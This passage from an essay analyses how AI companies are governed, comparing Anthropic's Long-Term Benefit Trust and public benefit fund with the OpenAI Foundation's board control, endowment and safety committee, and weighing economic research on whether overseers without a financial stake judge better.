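If the trustees took a public position on any of these events, it barely figured in the debate about the company. In October, Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed nine reasons for doubting Anthropic's commitment to safety, including the rewritten policy and the letter to Congress. Amodei defended the company by listing decisions that had been costly to it, such as the clash with the Defense Department and a delay to its Mythos model. thezvi reproduced both lists, and neither includes an act of the Trust. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists the center's complaints as the abandoned pledge, the race to build self-improving AI and the company's lobbying on state laws, with no mention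 of the Trust.

Private advisers are often most useful when they don't speak publicly. A chief executive who expects the trustees to announce every disagreement will tell them less. Public criticism could also move the share price, expose confidential information and make it harder for the trustees to persuade managers next time. The trustees may have talked managers out of a bad decision without outsiders knowing.

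How strongly the Trust's public silence suggests that it is passive depends on how often an active Trust would speak out. Suppose an active Trust has a 10% chance of disagreeing publicly in any year, and a passive one has a 1% chance. Someone who starts by thinking the two equally likely should, after three quiet years, lower the probability that the Trust is active from 50% to about 43%. If instead there were four serious tests, each with a 30% chance of leading an active Trust to disagree publicly and a 1% chance for a passive one, silence through all four would lower the probability to about 20%. These numbers are invented, and the tests are not really independent, but silence is weak evidence only if one thinks good trustees would nearly always keep quiet.

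The trustees could say more without revealing their advice or anything else confidential. They could confirm that the board consulted them about the February rewrite, or that they received a full account of the intrusions. The public would then know that the formal process had worked. The unfilled seats deserve more weight than the lack of statements, because choosing directors is the trustees' job and outsiders can see whether they have done it.

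### Good appointments or no opposition?

The favourable reading of this record is that the Trust works by choosing good directors and then letting them do their jobs, which is how Anthropic describes it. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company said in its registration statement that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Directors the trustees chose also hold important positions. Two make up the safety and risk committee, and a third, Hastings, is lead independent director, a role that usually involves speaking for the outside directors when an executive chairs the board, as Daniela Amodei does at Anthropic.

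On this view, the lack of public conflict is not surprising. Anthropic's founders say they want a safe transition to advanced AI, and they have turned down business to defend some of their principles. Trustees who mostly agree with them would have little to oppose. Shah has said that the Trust's role is to appoint directors who will balance the company's commitments to stockholders and to its mission. The Trust can do that successfully for years without removing anyone.

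The unfavourable reading is that the Trust has never visibly opposed management. It has elected well-regarded executives whom the founders welcomed, and it has not publicly removed a director or objected to a decision. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. More than two years later, the Trust has a stronger legal right to act, but that criticism still applies.

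The appointments support the favourable reading better than their timing does. Hastings and Narasimhan have the standing to disagree with a founder, and nobody has offered evidence that the trustees picked them to be compliant. But trustees who rely on directors for influence need enough of them and should treat an empty seat as an emergency. From May to October 2026 they did not visibly do so. The Trust may have been giving good advice throughout that period, but for most of its existence Anthropic's managers could have ignored its advice and still won the vote.

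## How does a foundation funded by the company's equity differ?

The Trust lost its majority on Anthropic's board when one director resigned. That could not happen to the OpenAI Foundation, because it appoints every director of OpenAI's business. The Foundation is a non-profit that also owns a large part of that business. Its shares give it the means to hire its own experts and make very large grants, but they lose value if OpenAI gives up profit for safety.

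OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares in it. The Foundation's wealth is now mainly stock in the company it is supposed to oversee. This arrangement is unusual in the United States but has a long history in Denmark, where a foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

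### A charity with $167 billion

When the restructuring closed, OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant for more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

A tax filing shows that the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had begun that year with about $14 million. The $167 billion total made it the country's largest charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University.

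The 26% is probably out of date. In 2026 investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion, as Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* reports. That money buys about 14% of the company. If the Foundation bought no new shares and had no protection against dilution, its stake would fall to about 22% once the investors had paid in full. The stake would still be worth more than before, at nearly $190 billion.

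The Foundation could still elect the board with a smaller stake, because OpenAI gave it a separate right to do so. An ordinary shareholder with 26% of the votes could not elect a board alone. Both the Foundation and the Trust therefore have more power than their ownership would normally bring, though the Trust's case is more extreme because it owns no equity.

Some critics thought the Foundation should have received much more. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair price for what the non-profit gave up would have left it with over half of the shares. He may be right about the price, but a foundation with half of the shares would also lose twice as much as one with a quarter whenever OpenAI made a costly decision.

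### Choosing every director

Stokel-Walker explains that the Foundation can appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors, a right confirmed in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. Anthropic's Trust can fill only four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board.

The Foundation's directors are much closer to management than the trustees are. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also joined the company's board. They included Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom the Foundation is supposed to oversee. Bret Taylor chairs both bodies. Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

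OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. The appointment of Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, in September 2026 appears to fulfil that promise.

Suppose the Foundation has nine directors, seven of whom also sit on the company's board, and those seven have approved a release that the other two think is dangerous. Removing a company director over it would take five votes, so at least three of the seven would have to decide that they had been wrong, and some might be voting on their own removal. Anthropic's trustees would not face this problem, because none of them sits on the company's board.

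OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to let its mission and commercial success advance together. Another, more practical argument is that board members routinely see a company's forecasts, test results and legal advice, while Anthropic's trustees have to ask for information and may be refused. The Foundation is likely to be better informed than the Trust but less detached from the decisions it has to judge.

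Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law expert at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement protected the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mostly handing out grants. But she thought that, with so many directors on both boards, it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

### Stopping a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to change its safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. In the contested release described earlier, Anthropic's trustees needed two new directors and perhaps three weeks to win a vote for delay. OpenAI's committee could stop a release the day it judged a model unsafe, without persuading or replacing anyone on the company's board.

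Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, a group of staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman or a designated substitute then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and that decision stands unless the committee steps in.

The committee's independence also depends on the Foundation's board. A board can normally change the membership of its own committees, so directors who disliked a halt might be able to replace the people who ordered it. OpenAI has kept Kolter, the committee's chair, off the company's board, which protects him from some commercial pressure, but the other members need similar protection to resist a determined chief executive.

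Anthropic's rules on this point are less explicit. Kevin Frazier, an AI law specialist, said he had not seen a clear mandate in the company's prospectus for leaving a decision about a dangerous model to the board.

### The attorneys general as outside supervisors

OpenAI's non-profit was a Delaware charity based in California, so it needed the attorneys general of both states to accept the restructuring. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring. OpenAI accepted them in the memorandum with California and a "Statement of No Objection" from Delaware.

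The campaign considers the mission-only rule for safety and security decisions the most important of these. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In those decisions, its directors may not trade that mission against shareholders' returns, whereas Anthropic's directors may make such a trade.

This is an advantage of OpenAI's design, at least on paper. Directors don't have to explain why an expensive delay was fair to investors, and they can't lawfully base a decision to release a model on the revenue it would bring. But they can usually find a reason connected to the mission. They might say that people will benefit from a new model, or that a competitor's would be more dangerous, and it would be hard to prove in court that they were really thinking about money.

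The attorneys general can enforce the conditions without owning any shares. Nobody has a similar role at Anthropic. Delaware's attorney general is also to receive advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance, so the state can object before they take effect.

State supervision is limited because the lawyers in an attorney general's office deal with charities of every kind, and few of them could judge a disputed safety test. The office also gets most of its information from the company. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little. An attorney general is better placed to stop OpenAI from removing a safeguard than to notice that the company has stopped using it.

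It is less clear who could take away the Foundation's own powers. The Delaware rule that lets the Trust block charter changes that would harm its share should protect the Foundation too, unless OpenAI's charter makes an exception. But the Foundation's board might consent to a change, since most of its members also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general would then be the most likely obstacle.

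The main differences between the two overseers are these:

| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Appoints and removes all directors; its safety committee can halt a release |
| Economic claim | None | 26% in October 2025, probably less now, plus a warrant |
| Budget | No endowment; can ask Anthropic for resources | $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, almost all tied to OpenAI |
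| Overlap with management | No trustee is a director or executive | Most directors sit on both boards; the chief executive is one of them |
| Outside supervisor | None; the company and certain stockholders can enforce the trust agreement | Attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Who can remove its powers | Founders and employees voting together, on thezvi's reading | Normally only with the Foundation's consent, under the attorneys general's supervision |

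### What a delay costs each overseer

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and its overseer is considering a safety delay that would cut that value by 10%, or $100 billion. A foundation that holds 26% of the shares would lose $26 billion of its endowment. The Trust would lose nothing, because its holding has no monetary value.

The Foundation would lose more than the $25 billion it pledged in October 2025 for health and what it calls AI resilience. Its directors would not lose their own money, but they might have to tell medical researchers that there was less to give away. Decent people may find this harder to ignore than a loss to their own savings, because they can see it as harm to patients.

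The $26 billion may exaggerate the cost, however. If investors expect OpenAI to release the same model three months later, most of the fall should reverse, and the Foundation doesn't have to sell its shares in the meantime. If it needed to raise $1 billion while the price was down by 10%, it would have to sell shares that were worth $1.11 billion before the delay, so the temporary fall would cost it about $110 million. The Foundation could lose the full $26 billion only if the delay did permanent damage, for example if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there.

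A stake can also make an overseer more careful, because accidents hurt the share price. Suppose an immediate release carries a 2% chance of an accident that would halve the company's value, and the delay would remove that risk. The expected loss to shareholders is $10 billion, of which the foundation's part is $2.6 billion. That is a tenth of what the foundation would lose from the delay, so it would still do better financially by releasing the model now.

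Now suppose the accident would also do $10 trillion of damage to people outside the company. A 2% chance of that is an expected loss of $200 billion, twice the cost of the delay, so delaying is clearly better for the world. But this damage doesn't affect the value of the foundation's shares unless courts make the company pay for it. The figures are invented, but Anthropic gave this kind of large gap between a company's losses and the public's as its reason for creating the Trust.

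OpenAI's mission-only rule is meant to correct for this. Its directors may not count investors' losses when deciding safety questions, and the Foundation is an investor. But when Taylor announced the restructuring, he said that the business and the Foundation would both advance the mission (Fortune, 2025) and that the Foundation's stake would be worth more as the company succeeded. If grants from the endowment serve the mission, a director could argue that a $26 billion loss harms the mission too. The rule would work better if it expressly forbade directors to count the value of the Foundation's shares.

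Anthropic's trustees have no endowment to protect, so they aren't tempted to make this argument. They can still consider the company's losses, because the Trust's purpose includes the interests of stockholders, and a sensible trustee would not ignore a $100 billion loss. But the money would be other people's, and the trustees could weigh it against the danger without any loss to an institution they run.

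### What the Foundation can buy

The Foundation can pay for things that the trustees would have to ask Anthropic to provide. For instance, it could employ a permanent team to test OpenAI's models. Fifty researchers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, or 5% of the $1 billion that the Foundation promised to spend in 2026. The team could advise the safety committee before a disputed release if OpenAI gave it access to the model.

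Money also lets the Foundation work on dangers that a board can't remove by controlling one company. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes a programme on AI resilience, which covers model safety, tools for young users and preparation for natural and AI-enabled biological threats. If another developer releases a model that helps someone make a pathogen, better disease surveillance could save lives. Anthropic's trustees could only advise their company to spend money on such work.

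The Foundation's early grants were tiny compared with its present wealth. In 2024 it gave away about $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund that has since closed and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to over 200 organisations.

Even $1 billion is only about 0.6% of the assets in the Foundation's tax filing. American private foundations generally have to spend around 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the Foundation is not a private foundation. It has reasons to spend slowly, since it was still looking for an executive director in March 2026 and may not want to sell a large block of OpenAI stock. But as long as a foundation expects its shares to keep rising, it can justify delaying its spending.

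Some of the OpenAI Foundation's senior staff come from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its AI resilience programme, and Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, leads its work with civil society. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the life sciences programme, came from an outside funder, Coefficient Giving. Zaremba understands the technology far better than a typical grant officer, but he might find it awkward to fund research showing that his former colleagues had been careless.

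Large grants could also make outside critics less independent. Few funders support AI safety research on a large scale. If the Foundation becomes one of the biggest, university laboratories and campaign groups may hesitate to criticize OpenAI while their applications are under review. Anthropic's trustees can't discourage criticism this way, even unintentionally, because they have no grants to give.

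An endowment made of OpenAI shares is also an unreliable source of money for victims of an accident at OpenAI. A disaster that halved the company's value would halve the value of those shares, which are most of the Foundation's wealth, just when the victims needed help. The Foundation could reduce this risk by gradually selling shares and buying other investments, as charities often do with a large gift of stock. It would then also lose less money from a safety delay.

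### Anthropic puts the money in a separate fund

Anthropic's Trust has control but no equity, and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is to hold equity without votes. At OpenAI, a single body has both control and equity.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the fund on 18 October, a month before the listing. Subject to stockholders' approval, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, plus another 2%, if the board agrees, for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. thezvi notes that the fund is to hold non-voting Class N shares, which turn into Class A shares when sold. The fund therefore can't help the founders or the trustees win a shareholder vote, but whoever buys its shares can vote them.

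In the earlier example of a $1 trillion company whose value falls by 10%, a fund with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion. With the same fall from Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, it would lose $7.5 billion. The people who choose most of the board would still lose no money. In OpenAI's design, the Foundation's directors hold both roles, so the people who can order a delay also run the charity that would lose money from it.

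The separation is weaker on Anthropic's board. The directors will decide whether the fund receives its extra shares, and those shares depend on growth. Anthropic has not disclosed the baseline, but if it were $1.5 trillion, a 50% rise would raise the company's value to $2.25 trillion and could increase the fund's stake from 5% to 7%. The stake's value would then more than double, from $75 billion to $157.5 billion. A director who cared about the fund's work would therefore have a stronger reason to want growth than an ordinary shareholder with the same 5%.

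When Anthropic announced the fund, it said it would give details of the fund's governance and structure in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund is to be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, and an owner normally controls such a company unless its governing agreement provides otherwise. By default, then, Anthropic's board would have the final say over who runs the fund and what it gives away.

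The Trust would have an indirect say, because it elects most of that board. The legal form does not give the trustees a vote on grants or a right to choose the fund's managers. There is a good argument for keeping them out of grant-making, since trustees who decided how to spend the money would soon start to care how much of it there was. A right to veto the fund's managers, or to stop Anthropic from closing the fund, would carry much less of that risk.

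Anthropic said it chose this form over a registered charity so that it could move easily between different kinds of giving, from large donations to direct payments. A charity can do some of this, but it has to show that its payments serve a charitable purpose, which might be awkward for a fund that wanted to send money to millions of people.

Anthropic also gains control and privacy from this choice. American charities must make a tax filing available to the public, which is how people learned the size of the OpenAI Foundation's assets and grants. A company's wholly owned subsidiary does not normally file one. Anthropic plans to publish a public-benefit report, but will decide what to include unless its charter or the law requires particular figures. Attorneys general also have far less authority over a company's subsidiary than over a charity.

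This leaves a lot to Anthropic's good intentions. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that experts think the company's governance gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, expects the real test when the public benefit becomes expensive. For the fund, that might be the first year Anthropic wants to keep its shares for a takeover or to pay its staff.

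Elon Musk, who runs the competing developer xAI, recommended that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. That would put the money out of the company's reach, but $75 billion divided equally among Americans comes to only about $220 each. A fund can direct much larger sums to the people AI has harmed most.

Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's equity for lobbying or political donations in any country. The promise does not cover the company's other money, so it mainly prevents Anthropic from funding political activity with assets it has described as belonging to the public benefit.

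The fund is better suited to some harms than to others. If AI replaces many workers, Anthropic will probably be earning a great deal, and the fund will be rich when those workers need help. But a serious accident with one of Anthropic's own models would shrink the fund by lowering the value of the company's stock.

The fund is also only part of what Anthropic's owners have promised to give away. With the co-founders' pledges and a programme that matches employees' donations, about 20% of the company's shares will go to public purposes, worth roughly $300 billion at the listing valuation. That is more than the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025. But hundreds of donors will decide how to spend most of it, and giving doesn't entitle any of them to appoint Anthropic's directors.

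### Patagonia's version of the split

Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, separated votes from money in a similar way in 2022. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. They gave the other 98%, which has no votes, to the Holdfast Collective, a non-profit that works on environmental causes. Each year Patagonia pays Holdfast the profits it doesn't reinvest, which the company estimated at about $100 million.

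If Patagonia were worth $3 billion, the value commonly reported at the time, a 10% fall would cost Holdfast $294 million and the trust $6 million. Holdfast would bear nearly all of the loss but could not vote to prevent it. Unlike the Class T share, the trust's shares carry a small economic interest, though the trust's purpose is to protect the company's values, not to make money for anyone.

Patagonia's trust has much more power than Anthropic's. It holds every vote, so it can choose the whole board, and neither founders nor employees can overrule it. Patagonia also has no outside investors. Anthropic needed far more capital than a clothing company, and most of its shares belong to investors who want a return. It would have struggled to raise that money if the trustees had held every vote.

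Patagonia's non-profit side is also more independent, at least in form, because Holdfast is a separate organisation, whereas Anthropic will own its fund outright. But the Chouinard family guides both the trust and Holdfast, so the same people influence the company and the money it gives away. Patagonia's system relies on one family's commitment to its cause, much as Anthropic's relies on its founders.

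Holdfast can also spend money on politics, because American law allows its type of non-profit to lobby and support candidates. Chouinard wanted it to be able to campaign for environmental laws. Anthropic ruled out political spending for its fund, probably with good reason, since a company that sells to governments and faces new regulation would have an obvious interest in the outcome.

Patagonia pays Holdfast out of its profits, so Holdfast never has to sell its shares and has no particular reason to care about their price. A fund that holds stock in a fast-growing company usually has to sell some of it to raise cash. Anthropic's fund could avoid selling if the company began paying dividends, but Anthropic has about $900 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to Zinner. Until it pays dividends, the amount the fund can give to displaced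 workers or anyone else will depend on Anthropic's share price when the fund sells.

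## Does having no stake lead to better judgement?

Anthropic's trustees have no financial reason to want its share price to rise, unlike people whose wealth or work depends on it. The company designed the Trust on the theory that this makes them better judges when profit and public safety conflict. Economists have more often argued that people watch a company most carefully when they own part of it. There is some evidence for both views, but nearly all of it concerns companies that were losing money rather than endangering the public.

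### The case for a disinterested judge

A financial stake can affect a director's judgement even without corruption. Safety tests often give ambiguous results, and a director who would lose a fortune from a delay may honestly find them more reassuring than a colleague with no stake would. An NDTV opinion column, *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, argues that the co-founders may sincerely want safe AI but still have a huge financial interest in growth. Each is worth about $20 billion, so a delay that cut the share price by 10% would make each of them about $2 billion poorer on paper. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts also warned that commercial demands could cloud decisions about delaying risky models.

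Other professions have strict rules against financial stakes. American federal judges can't hear a case if they own even one share in a company involved in it, and auditors can't own shares in the companies whose accounts they check. Hardly anyone thinks a judge would study the evidence harder if they stood to gain from the outcome. But a higher court can reverse a judge, and an auditor who misses a fraud can lose a licence or face a lawsuit. Anthropic's trustees can't own shares in the company either, but they have much less to fear if they do the job badly.

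Having no stake also makes an overseer's approval more believable. Suppose one new model in ten is unsafe, and two overseers both approve every safe model. If the one who owns stock also approves 60% of the unsafe models, a model that overseer approves has about a 6% chance of being unsafe. If the one without stock approves only 30% of the unsafe models, the chance is about 3%.

The effect reverses when the overseer objects. If a foundation lost $26 billion of its endowment by blocking a release, outsiders would have good reason to think it was worried. A trustee loses no money by objecting, so a sceptical investor might attribute the objection to excessive caution. But outsiders can learn from either kind of decision only if they hear about it.

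### Why economists want monitors to own shares

Agency theory is the branch of economics that studies people who act on behalf of others. Managers know more about a company than its owners do, and may prefer an easy life or a larger company to higher profits. Someone therefore has to check on them, but checking is also work, and that person may be lazy too. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked who would monitor the monitor, and proposed that the monitor keep whatever is left after the firm has paid everyone else.

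Suppose 20 extra hours studying a model's test results would raise by one percentage point the chance of catching a flaw that would cut Anthropic's value by 10%. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those hours are worth $1.5 billion to the shareholders as a group. They are worth $20 million to a co-founder with $20 billion of stock, $800 to a director with $800,000 of stock, and nothing to a trustee.

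In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Reiter, a researcher there, call overseers who answer only to themselves "agents without principals". They explain that such overseers are usually criticised for doing too little and for giving way to investors, founders and employees who own shares, so that the public benefit comes second. On this reasoning, trustees will read less and defer more. Opposing managers also means awkward meetings with people the trustees may like.

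But if the flaw would hurt only people outside the company, the 20 hours are worth nothing to the co-founder or the director either, while a delay would still cost them money.

There is also an economic argument for paying trustees a fixed fee. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards can backfire when only part of a job is easy to measure, because people neglect the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Paying trustees in stock would probably lead them to focus on the share price and neglect preventing disasters, which is harder to measure.

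A fixed fee doesn't give trustees a reason to work hard, though. They have to care about the job already, so it is fair to call the Trust a gamble on character, as Kevin Frazier did to Stokel-Walker.

### Votes without ownership

Legal scholars have a similar worry about voting. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in the 1980s that votes should match shares of the profit, because the people who gain or lose most from a decision have the best reason to get it right. Henry Hu and Bernard Black later studied "empty voting", in which investors keep their shares' votes but offset the financial risk with other trades.

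In a well-known example from 2004, the drug company Mylan agreed to buy a rival, King, at a high price. Perry Capital, a hedge fund that owned King shares and stood to profit from the deal, bought nearly 10% of Mylan and protected itself against changes in Mylan's share price. Perry could then vote for the deal without losing money on its Mylan shares if Mylan overpaid.

The trustees are literally empty voters, since the Class T share has no economic rights. But Perry was dangerous because it had money on the other side of the deal, and the trustees have no financial reason to want Anthropic to do badly. The example suggests that the trustees' other ties matter more than their lack of shares. A trustee who hoped for a job at Anthropic, or for a grant from its founders, would also have an outside interest, though one that favoured the company.

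The co-founders' votes are also partly separate from ownership. They have roughly 56% of the general vote but only about 9% of the stock, so if a decision cost the company $100 billion, they would bear about $9 billion of the loss. That might worry an ordinary investor, but it could be good for the public, because the founders can choose caution while other shareholders bear most of the cost.

### Amoral drift

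In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain how a company can abandon its principles even if most of its shareholders share them. They call this "amoral drift".

Suppose a company has a million shares worth $100 each. A bidder offers $110 a share because he plans to save money by polluting, which will do $30 million of damage to the neighbours. One shareholder owns 100 shares and would make $1,000 by selling. She would give up one cent to prevent each dollar of harm to strangers, so preventing all the damage is worth $300,000 to her.

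If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse the offer. But if there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that her shares decide the outcome, she feels responsible for only $300 of that $300,000. That is less than her $1,000 profit, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder wins even though they would all have preferred him to lose. Directors who expect this may adopt the dirty plan themselves to keep their jobs.

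Hart and Zingales suggested that founders could resist the drift by writing the company's principles into its charter, issuing shares with unequal votes, or creating an entrenched board like a charitable foundation's. Anthropic has done some version of each. A hostile bidder can't take control by tempting small shareholders to sell, because the founders and the Trust choose the whole board between them.

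*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against traditional shareholders but gave large amounts of equity to employees and technology suppliers they could not do without. It calls them "superstakeholders" and suggests that the drift may come from them instead. Employees normally have a reason to dislike risky strategies, since they could lose their jobs if things go wrong. Skilled AI developers have less to fear because they can easily find other work, and their stock gives them a large share of the gains.

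The sums have grown since then. NPR puts the equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each, though it is very unequally divided. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, also own very large stakes.

Trustees without shares could still come to think like the rest of the company. They learn about its models mainly from people who own stock, and the directors they elect own stock too. Fried and Reiter count Daniela Amodei, not Chris Liddell, among the four directors elected by the Trust in April 2026. If they are right, trustees with no financial stake had given one of the board seats they fill to a co-founder with one of the largest individual fortunes in the company.

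The theory of amoral drift would predict Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, but the decision is not strong evidence for the theory, since the trustees may have sincerely agreed with dropping the pledge.

### When overseers do too much

Fried and Reiter think the standard criticism of self-appointed overseers overlooks another danger, that people who bear none of the costs of a decision may do too much and hurt both the investors and their own cause. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000.

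When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, it agreed to let an independent board look after the company's social mission. Nine of the board's 11 directors chose one another and their successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do. For about 20 years the board settled its disagreements with Unilever in private. In July 2021, against Unilever's wishes, the board decided not to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner because it objected to sales in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967.

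Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, including in the disputed territories. The directors had harmed the parent company and got the opposite of what they wanted.

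Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI's board in 2023, whose outside directors held no equity. They dismissed Sam Altman, apparently in part because they thought the safety mission required it, and most of them soon lost their seats. But Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so the episode is a doubtful example of overseers who cared too much about safety.

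Two companies are a small sample, and Fried and Reiter do not claim that such boards always fail. They disclose that Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. It is hard to know how much of the trouble came from the directors' lack of shares, since boards full of large shareholders have made ruinous decisions too.

The Ben & Jerry's case shows that people without shares can have strong interests of other kinds. Anuradha Mittal, who chaired the board from 2018, also ran a non-profit that worked on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and received money from the Ben & Jerry's foundation. Trustees can favour a cause as strongly as an investor favours a higher share price, and this is easier when their purpose is as broad as the long-term benefit of humanity.

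Fried and Reiter think the risk is lower at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees may take investors' interests into account, and when Fried and Reiter wrote, a large enough majority of stockholders could remove the trustees.

### Do directors with shares act sooner?

*Director ownership, corporate performance, and management turnover* (Bhagat, Carey and Elson, 1999) is the classic test of the economists' view. It examines large American companies between 1992 and 1996, and measures outside directors' shareholdings in dollars because a million-dollar stake may be a tiny part of a company but matter a great deal to the person who owns it. Companies whose outside directors owned more stock tended to perform better, and were more likely to replace their chief executive when they performed badly.

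The study shows a correlation, and some of the causation could run the other way. Directors' shares are worth more when a company does well, and people who plan to be active directors may buy more stock. But the result about dismissals is harder to explain this way, and it supports the idea that owners are quicker to act against a manager who is losing their money.

The trustees' hardest case would be a chief executive who is making shareholders rich by putting the public at risk. Directors with large stakes would have less reason to dismiss that person. The study can't show how directors behave in this situation, because its measure of managers was the company's performance, not the harm they did to others.

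Independent directors are in a position closer to the trustees', but research on them has produced mixed results. In 1992 Britain's Cadbury Committee recommended that companies have at least three outside directors and separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive. Dahya, McConnell and Travlos found in *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover* that chief executives left more often afterwards and that their departures were more closely linked to poor performance.

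American rules had less effect. In *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, Kay and Vojtech studied the minimum standards of director independence that stock exchanges and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 introduced. The companies that had to change most reduced the share of chief executives' pay that came in stock by 30% to 60%. But the rules didn't reduce excessive pay or lead to more dismissals.

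The result can even reverse depending on the years studied. Bhagat and Bolton's *Director Ownership, Governance and Performance*, which used data from 1998 to 2007, found that greater board independence was associated with worse operating performance before 2002 and better performance afterwards. But independent directors may well own stock, so these studies do not compare overseers who own shares with overseers who own none.

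Directors also have a reason to be careful even if they own no shares. In *Under Pressure*, Bates, Becher and Wilson (2025) report that the chance of a director leaving after poor stock performance rose from 15% in the mid-2000s to 26% in the late 2010s. They also found that directors who left after poor performance were significantly less likely to get new board seats.

Anthropic's trustees have reputations to protect as well, and a former head of the Federal Reserve has more to lose than most. But when a company's share price falls, investors can see who was on the board. Outsiders rarely know what the trustees were told or what they advised, so a careless trustee might never be embarrassed. More disclosure would give the trustees a stronger reason to be careful without giving them any stock.

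### Companies that foundations own

Denmark's foundation-owned companies suggest that people without a personal stake don't always grow careless. Foundations control many successful businesses there, including the brewer Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, and the foundations' board members don't keep the profits. Research summarised in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* has found that such companies are relatively profitable.

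In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen compared more than a hundred Danish companies owned by foundations. They measured "managerial distance", meaning how separate a foundation's board was from the company's management. This distance is greater, for example, when different people sit on the foundation's and the company's boards. Companies with more distance performed better, possibly because foundation directors who are not also running the company behave like "virtual owners" and judge its managers by their results.

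Anthropic's Trust is well separated from the company it oversees. The OpenAI Foundation is much less so, because its board overlaps with OpenAI's company board. If distance helps overseers judge safety as well as profit, this is a good reason to prefer Anthropic's arrangement.

But the Danish foundations own shares, even if their board members don't. Novo Nordisk's dividends pay for the foundation's medical research and other grants, so the foundation's board has to keep the company profitable. Fried and Reiter argue that the foundation and ordinary investors therefore want much the same thing. The Danish record shows that people can manage money carefully for an institution that needs it, but Anthropic's trustees don't act for such an institution. Hansmann and Thomsen also measured economic performance, not harm to the public.

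It is also doubtful whether the trustees feel like virtual owners. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points to their one-year terms and to the early departure of two trustees. Turnover has continued, and three of the four trustees in office at the listing had served less than 18 months. Longer terms might make them feel more responsible for the company, but trustees who thought like owners might also start to worry about its value.

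Overseers can give way under pressure, as happened at the Hershey Company, an American chocolate maker controlled by a charitable trust that supports a school. In 2002 the trustees proposed selling the trust's controlling stake, and the share price jumped by about a quarter. They dropped the plan after local opposition and a court order obtained by Pennsylvania's attorney general.

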